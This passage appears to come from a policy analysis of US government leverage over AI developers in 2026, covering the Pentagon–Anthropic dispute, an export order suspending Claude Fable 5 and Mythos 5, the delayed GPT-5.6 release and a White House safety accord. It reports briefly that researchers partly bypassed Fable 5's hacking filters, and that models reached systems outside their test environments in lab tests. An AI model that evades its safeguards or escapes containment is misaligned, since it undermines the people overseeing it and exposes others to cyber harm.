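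The threat was also badly designed for getting agreement, because a threat changes a company's choice only if the company can avoid the harm by giving way. The government argued in court that it feared hidden changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have spared Anthropic the harm, though Hegseth had promised three days before that date that it would. If other developers believe the government's argument in court, they have less reason to yield late in a dispute and more reason to avoid starting one.

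The dispute may affect other developers more than it affects Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government meant to make a public example of the company, and that the likely audience was other AI firms and defence contractors. A supplier might quietly accept "all lawful uses" to avoid the same treatment. This would be anticipatory compliance, and there would be no dispute to record. But if Hegseth was right on February 24 that the other vendors had never raised such concerns, some of them would have accepted those terms anyway. Evidence that the government's treatment of Anthropic changed a supplier's behaviour would have to come from one that insisted on a restriction before February 27 and dropped it afterwards.

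Government purchasing gave the Pentagon strong leverage over terms that Anthropic considered negotiable, but it failed to change terms the company treated as part of its identity, even when the amount at risk grew from $200 million to billions. The prospect of a court challenge also weakened the threat, since Lin suspended the broadest measures 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them.

| Entry | Episode record: the Pentagon and Anthropic |
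|---|---|
| Demand | Accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. An attempt to compel. |
| Instrument | Contract talks from autumn 2025, then an ultimatum and a threat to use the Defense Production Act. After the refusal, a ban across federal agencies and designations under sections 3252 and 4713. |
| What the firm would have done anyway | Almost certainly kept both exclusions, which had always been in its policy for the department. It might have loosened some other limits. |
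| Response | Removed most restrictions, refused to remove the two, and offered to help the department change supplier. |
| Speed | Public refusal two days after the ultimatum, following about three months of emails. |
| Cost to each side | Anthropic: Pentagon work, some customers and, by its own estimate, up to several billion dollars of 2026 revenue had all the measures stood. Government: replacing a model in active military use, disruption at civilian agencies and among contractors, and a court defeat. |
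| Reversal | None on the two exclusions. The department reaffirmed its designation on June 3, although parts of the government began working with Anthropic on Mythos in April. |
| Court test | Section 3252 designation and wider bans: suspended March 26, struck down August 27. Section 4713 designation: stay refused April 8, upheld 2–1 on September 25, rehearing petition pending in late November. |

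## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's supply chain designations in two courts, the US Department of Commerce ordered it to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same evening by switching off both models for all customers worldwide. It never challenged the order in court, and the department lifted it after 18 days, once the company had added a safeguard and promised closer cooperation.

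### The legal instrument

The Export Administration Regulations are the Commerce Department's rules on what companies may send out of the United States. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop or use a controlled item. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter normally checks a public control list to see whether its product needs a licence for a given country. The Biden administration wrote a rule that put the parameters of advanced AI models on the list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

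The bureau can bypass the list by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The June order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

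Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the law treats that as an export to India. The rule exempts lawful permanent residents.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to a Bloomberg account reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls this choice odd because the order covered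 foreigners of every nationality.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic first released Mythos in April through Project Glasswing, a programme for a small group of companies that could use the model's hacking skills to find and repair flaws in their own software. On June 9 it launched two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 was for trusted partners in Project Glasswing. The public could use Fable 5, the same model with strong filters against cybersecurity misuse.

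Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, got past part of Fable 5's filters, and the model identified some software vulnerabilities when it should have declined. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Jassy brought it up on a call about something else. In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, Cai and Haslett (2026) cite a source who said Amazon was answering an official request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

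Officials spent most of Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. A company source told Axios that a government caller at 1 p.m. gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Dario Amodei joined three calls with senior officials, including Bessent and Lutnick, and argued that the bypass was narrow. The officials, who had asked the National Security Agency to check Amazon's findings, did not change their minds. Anthropic kept the models running. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

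The order covered foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston. Many business customers reach the models through their own software, so Anthropic may not know which employee sent a request. The ban even applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

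Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government was trying to remove Fable for everyone and used export law to do it. The sequence of events supports this, since officials asked for a complete withdrawal before they imposed any rule about foreigners. But export law let Commerce cut off everyone only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. A developer that checked identity documents, as banks do, could have kept serving Americans and lost only its foreign users.

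### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or divert the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what made the risk unacceptable. Officials gave fuller reasons to reporters and on social media. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix a serious weakness or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing a bypass was possible.

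Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never raised this in the talks about Fable. Some weeks earlier, officials had objected to Mythos access for a foreign telecommunications company that they suspected of Chinese ties, and Anthropic cut the company off. The White House says it had threatened export controls by then, while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic acted without any such threat.

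The different reasons would justify different measures. A flaw in Fable's filters would not justify withdrawing Mythos 5, which had fewer filters and went only to vetted partners. Fear that China might get hold of Mythos would justify checking those partners, but it does not explain a 90-minute deadline for a public product.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding and how the government had acted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the flaws the model had found minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that several weaker models had reproduced the results in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.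 Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the research.

These comparisons cover only what Amazon got out of the model. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, the danger is the capability behind the filter, and even a trivial leak suggests that a worse one may follow. Anthropic answered that narrow bypasses are common and do not give access to the model's other capabilities. It said that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious Amazon's finding was. The National Security Agency has not published its assessment, so outsiders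 cannot judge whether officials had a better reason to expect something worse.

Anthropic had a stronger complaint about the procedure. It had tested Fable 5 with the US government before the launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the planned release several times and that they did not object. Other accounts from the company's side describe explicit approval. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had published much the same proposal days before the letter.

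### Users in Europe and Britain

Allied governments learned of the cut-off when it happened. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that businesses and public bodies lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was among them, and Brussels had to raise the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, replied that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* (2026). The Commission also warned that such controls should not discriminate.

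Britain had more reason to expect special treatment. Its AI Security Institute had been one of a handful of organisations to examine both models before their release, a minister told the House of Lords on June 16 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The British government asked for an exemption but did not get one, The Next Web reported.

European politicians from several parties responded with calls for home-grown AI. The law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagreed with those who saw the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He thought it might reflect a real security concern or a disproportionate reaction. Americans lost the models too, which supports his view of the intent. Any European hospital or bank that used Fable 5 still lost access to it, whatever the intent.

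American organisations also got access back first. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. About 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained the model, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners. European and British users of Fable 5 had to wait until the order ended for everyone.

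The order also had drawbacks for the United States. Investors value American AI companies on the assumption that the whole world will buy their best models, and Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quoted a Deutsche Bank strategist who warned that a lasting restriction would be bad news for US technology firms.

### What Anthropic undertook

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments recorded in his letter: Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick did not set out criteria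 for doing so or any right to a hearing. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer that sued over the order, so it had an interest in emphasising these gaps.

Anthropic published more detailed undertakings of its own:

- It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.
- It promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and its own staff to help test them.
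- It promised to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It set aside computing power and staff for joint research, and agreed to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating the severity of a bypass. The scale would score how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find.

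It is hard to know how much of this the order caused. Anthropic described its four commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. It would probably have repaired the filter eventually, since it routinely updates its safeguards, though Sacks says that Amodei refused to. A source close to the company denies that he refused. The order had more influence on the timing of the repair and on the wider early access. Officials had reportedly demanded filters that nobody could bypass but did not get them. Anthropic and many outside experts think no developer can build such filters today.

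### Whether the order was lawful

An order about access to a model is lawful under the export regulations only if access counts as an export. A Fable 5 user types a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's parameters or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and notes that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from them.

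Commerce could argue that a model's answers also leak technology. A rival laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own system on the replies, a process known as distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing so. The essay considers the compiled-program rule a strong reply, because under the regulations the mere possibility of laborious extraction does not count in that case either. Rozenshtein says the government could instead treat dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign access would then depend on showing that Anthropic's filters could not block such answers. He also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

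Lawyers disagreed about how much this weakened the order. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply chain label. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had held the consultation and given the public notice that the 2018 Act requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology.

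No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic's compliance is not evidence that the order was valid, because a company facing heavy penalties has reason to obey a doubtful order until a judge lifts it. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' test, the government has now used this power and shown that it works in practice, but no one knows whether it would survive a legal challenge.

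### Why Anthropic obeyed and did not sue

Anthropic did not defy a binding order in either the Pentagon dispute or the June case, so the two differ less than they appear to. In February it refused a contract term, as any supplier may, and then sued over the punishment. The June letter placed a legal duty on the company. Anthropic could still have obeyed under protest and sued, so its decisions to switch the models off and not to go to court need separate explanations.

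Criminal liability is the best explanation for the shutdown. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, far more than under the Defense Production Act. The events of June 12 are unusually close to an experiment, because the models and Amazon's evidence stayed the same while the legal pressure changed. At 1 p.m. officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models, and it kept them running, even after they said that export rules were coming. A few hours later the same officials imposed a legal duty with the same aim, and the company complied that night. This doesn't show whether Anthropic feared the penalties or was following a general policy of obeying the law, and the afternoon's calls may have convinced it that officials were serious. Still, the episode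 includes a nonbinding request to withdraw something, which a comparison of the two disputes lacked, and that request failed.

The order's immediate effect also contributed to the shutdown. Each foreign user served after 5:21 p.m. might have counted as a violation, so Anthropic had no time to ask a judge first. But this explains only the first days, because Anthropic had 18 days to sue in June, and in March it had sued the Pentagon five days after receiving its notices.

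Complying also did Anthropic less harm than it would have in February. The company had been selling Fable 5 for only three days, and its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online. Switching off a model temporarily did not require Anthropic to give up a principle, and its chief executive had just argued that governments should have the power to block releases. Defying the order would have risked prosecution weeks after Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, had filed confidentially to go public. A long ban would have been much worse because rivals would have taken its customers, so Anthropic had good reason to want the dispute over quickly.

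The order's doubtful legal basis gave Anthropic a reason to sue, but the Export Control Reform Act made a lawsuit harder to win. The act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary statute for challenging federal agencies, so a company has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic also had less evidence of retaliation than in the Pentagon case, where officials publicly denounced the company as they punished it. The export letter gave a security reason, though Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and said it showed he had been right to exclude Anthropic.

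Anthropic probably stayed out of court mainly because it was negotiating with the government. Sacks wrote within days that the problem "should be easily resolved", and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. A lawsuit might have ended those meetings without lifting the order any sooner. In the Pentagon case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures 17 days after the suit was filed, and the export order lasted 18 days. The D.C. Circuit had also refused in April to suspend a security measure against Anthropic. The company has not published its reasons, so this explanation is inferred from the timing. One weakness is that Anthropic still did not sue after the talks reached an impasse on June 16.

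The order had very high leverage over the shutdown, more than 0.9. If officials had shown no concern, the chance that Anthropic would have withdrawn both models on June 12 was probably below 2%, and after the letter it was above 95%. The afternoon's request had far less leverage, perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 before anyone knew how Anthropic would respond. The cut-off of the telecommunications company a few weeks earlier suggests that requests work better when the developer would lose only one customer. That success became public only because the larger dispute led people on both sides to talk about it, so similar ones may have gone unreported.

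| Entry | Episode record: the June 2026 export order |
|---|---|
| Demand | Withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or fix the weakness in Fable's filters; then stop all access by foreign nationals. An attempt to stop. |
| Instrument | Phone calls with a 90-minute deadline, then an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations, with a threat of criminal and civil penalties. |
| What the firm would have done anyway | Almost certainly kept both models online. It would probably have repaired the filter later, and it already tested models with the government. |
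| Response | Refused the request; obeyed the order in full and went beyond its wording by cutting off Americans too. Added a filter and gave undertakings on testing and information. |
| Speed | Under five hours from letter to shutdown. |
| Cost to each side | Anthropic: 18 days without its newest models, and a filter that blocks more harmless requests. Government: anger among allies, interrupted cyber defence work and doubts about the reliability of US suppliers. |
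| Reversal | Partial release of Mythos 5 on June 26; order lifted June 30 after Anthropic's commitments. Commerce kept the right to reimpose it. |
| Court test | None. A customer sued on June 23 and dropped the case after access returned. |

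## Requests without legal force: GPT-5.6, model reviews and the White House accord

Developers sometimes do what the US government asks even though no law obliges them to. On June 2, 2026, ten days before the export order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their strongest models to officials before release. Later that month OpenAI delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 by 13 days because officials asked it to. In September six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that carries no penalties. Leverage is harder to estimate for requests than for binding orders, because a company that complies may have feared something worse or may have agreed with the request.

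### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with cybersecurity. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review process for new AI models. They had to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that level, after consulting other officials. Because only hacking ability counts, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process.

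A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose them. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release. If a developer finished a covered model on September 1, officials could test it for the rest of the month, and selected banks and power companies could start using it on October 1. The order does not specify how long the partners would have exclusive access, and it contains no request that developers delay a public launch.

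Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no remedy under the order. Tillipman (2026) writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the NSA director can designate a model even if its developer never asked for a review.

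The administration had quarrelled over how far the order should go. Politico described three camps, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Pete Hegseth's camp wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos, and David Sacks's put innovation first. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured the voluntary first look that the order adopted. In May the White House called off a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The signed order allows 30 days of access. The May draft had allowed up to 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

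If industry pressure explains that change, companies got the government to cut its demand by two-thirds before any of them had to respond to it. An account that began on June 2 would leave this out and show only cooperation. Within days, OpenAI promised to give the government early access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

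### Model testing at the Commerce Department

The government was already testing models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On May 5, 2026, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined and that it had renegotiated the older agreements. By then, according to Tillipman, CAISI had reported more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

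Companies have their own reasons to want this testing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists government resources that no private firm can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their agreements after Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, when they were presumably under less pressure to be tested.

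Fear of harsher measures also had some influence. Sources at top AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with a new White House effort. Its article *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) explained that the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". This is direct evidence that companies cooperated to avoid stronger government action, though it comes from unnamed sources. It dates from early May, before Commerce had used export controls on any AI model.

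The executive order gave the NSA the decisive judgement. It requires officials to consult CAISI's parent agency, among others, but gives CAISI itself no role. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about this from Axios' *AI+ Government*. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing in private, and within weeks it was testing GPT-5.6.

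### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a family of three OpenAI models, the strongest of which is Sol. OpenAI planned to release it to everyone on June 26. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners instead. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

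A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own tests gave the concern some support. Sol had improved most in cybersecurity. Against Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level in its safety policy.

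On June 24 Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI could see from Anthropic's case that testing alone offered little protection, since Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before launching it.

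OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. It sent officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback. Roytburg and Nolan reported that the government had to clear customers first, while OpenAI's blog post said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Nobody published criteria for choosing the customers, so outsiders cannot tell how much say officials had. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given its "green light", and OpenAI released all three models to the public on July 9.

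OpenAI was openly reluctant, and Altman told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases. He also announced as "bad news" that customers would get a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", in a public post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The company said it accepted a short-term step because it was the best route to general availability within weeks.

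A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, adding that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June 2 order's disclaimer and described the tests and meetings as voluntary.

The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have launched to everyone on June 26 without breaking any rule. But Altman was describing what OpenAI would have done without the request, which is the baseline for Dahl's subtraction, and the official's statement doesn't contradict him. The denial also matters in practice, because if officials made no decision, a customer left off the list had nothing to challenge in court. Legion LegalTech, by contrast, could sue because Commerce had issued an export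 order.

### The argument that this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June export order in effect turned a voluntary programme into a licensing system. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI before becoming a critic, similarly described the system since Mythos as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". The critics worry less about the tests than about officials' discretion. With no published criteria or appeal process, officials could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor's through.

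The table compares GPT-5.6 with what a licensing statute would ordinarily provide.

| Feature | Ordinary licensing law | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to ask first | Set by statute | None, and the June 2 order disclaims one |
| Standard | Public, at least in outline | None published |
| Time limit | Usually fixed in advance | None; the wait lasted 13 days |
| Appeal | To a court or tribunal | None, because officials say they decided nothing |
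| Penalty for going ahead | Set by statute | None stated, but Commerce had just cut off Anthropic's two newest models |

The last row matters most because a request works like a licence only if the company expects harmful consequences for ignoring it. The best evidence would therefore come from companies that refused such requests.

The clearest case is Anthropic, which declined to withdraw its two models on the afternoon of June 12 and received a binding order from Commerce the same day. The order may not have been a punishment for refusing, since it was prompted by the weakness that Amazon's researchers had found. Even so, another developer could reasonably have concluded that officials might turn to stronger measures if a request failed.

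Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the safety accord that other companies agreed at a White House lunch in September, although their leaders attended (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). No penalty is known to have followed. This shows that a company can stay out of a voluntary pledge, but not that it can safely launch a powerful hacking model against officials' wishes, where much more is at stake. Microsoft had also already joined CAISI's testing programme in May.

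Tillipman points to a milder penalty than an export order, which is a disadvantage in winning federal contracts. The leading developers all sell to the federal government and want to sell more. An agency choosing between suppliers can score a company higher for taking part in the reviews. Later it can make participation a condition of bidding, and its main contractors can pass the condition on to their own suppliers. FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services, developed in a similar way. It began as guidance to agencies, became in practice a requirement for selling them cloud services, and was eventually written into law.

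Her argument is mostly a forecast, because she cites no contract that already requires participation in the new reviews. The Pentagon dispute also showed that the government's buying power has limits, since Anthropic gave up far more than a contract to keep two restrictions. But lending officials a model for 30 days is a much smaller concession than abandoning a principle, so the prospect of government sales would probably be enough to persuade a developer to do it.

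The evidence supports a narrow version of the critics' claim. In the summer of 2026, developers had good reason to treat a government request about models with strong hacking abilities almost as an order. The government's leverage depended on their belief that Commerce would use export controls again, and no court had ruled on whether it could lawfully do so.

### A framework that nobody has published

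The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with industry the next day.

The text was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what was still unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both pieces give one critic's view, but whether these details are missing is a matter of fact.

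Tillipman accepts the case for keeping the test questions secret, since publishing them would let developers train their models to pass. But she objects that the government has also hidden the standard and left no meaningful way to contest a designation. She proposes that CAISI publish the general method and accredit outside testers, while the NSA supplies secret details of the threats.

The secrecy makes leverage harder to measure too. Near-universal participation would be strong evidence of leverage if the framework's requests are demanding, but it would mean almost nothing if they are minor, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued about treaties. Outsiders also cannot tell if a developer quietly refuses some of the requests.

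### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page safety agreement, which Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. Break-ins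 were a current concern because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and originally had no dates. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path to a self-regulation standard. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of relying so heavily on companies to police themselves.

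The accord is poor evidence of government leverage because much of it came from the industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to the reports Stan collected, Zuckerberg discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped him win over the other guests. Two of Politico's sources said that administration officials also helped to shape the text. The episode resembles Dahl's example of a corporation president whose staff readily agreed to policies that one of them had suggested. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also noted that the companies already took some of the steps or had promised to.

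The administration may have added more on December 3, when officials and the six companies agreed on dates. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, represented the government. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, previously led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. The table gives the dates that Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and notes how an outsider could check each one.

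| Deadline | Undertaking | What would show that a company had met it |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company names the team or its head |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company or the auditor announces the contract |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The published roadmap |
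| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The company publishes them, or the auditor confirms them |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises | The company reports the meeting |

These promises give the companies a lot of discretion. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls must monitor certain "critical areas", but nobody has fully defined them, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting.

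It was too soon to judge compliance when Stan's report appeared on December 6, because the earliest deadline was still more than three weeks away. The companies had no dates to meet until nine weeks after the signing, which suggests no great urgency. The most informative results in January will come from companies that had no outside evaluator before September. If one of them hires an auditor, the accord probably made a difference, whereas a company that only gives an existing evaluator a new title will have changed very little.

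### Companies that ask for binding rules

Several developers want more regulation than the administration does. OpenAI published its blueprint in the same week as the June executive order. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint would write recent and pending state AI laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

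Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 2026. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

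These proposals can affect how analysts read compliance even if Sacks's charge is false. If Congress passed Amodei's law and Anthropic obeyed it, that would be little evidence that the government could make Anthropic do something it opposed. The law could still have an effect, because a company may be willing to wait only if its rivals have to wait as well.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance of waiting 75 days if no rule exists. A rule that applied to that company alone would raise the chance to 60%, since the company would fight it in court and look for loopholes. A rule that applied to every developer would raise it to 95%. The leverage is the increase over 10%, so it is 0.50 for the targeted rule and 0.85 for the general one. The extra 35 points come from the assurance that rivals will wait too, so a government that assumed 0.85 when it singled out one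 company would overestimate its leverage.

The companies' objections are therefore more useful evidence of government leverage than their endorsements. Anthropic praised the June 2 order and then protested against the export order, which revealed how much power Commerce had. OpenAI called for federal rules but disliked having the government vet its customers one by one. Its acceptance of that arrangement is stronger evidence of leverage than its signature on the accord.

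### What the request to OpenAI achieved

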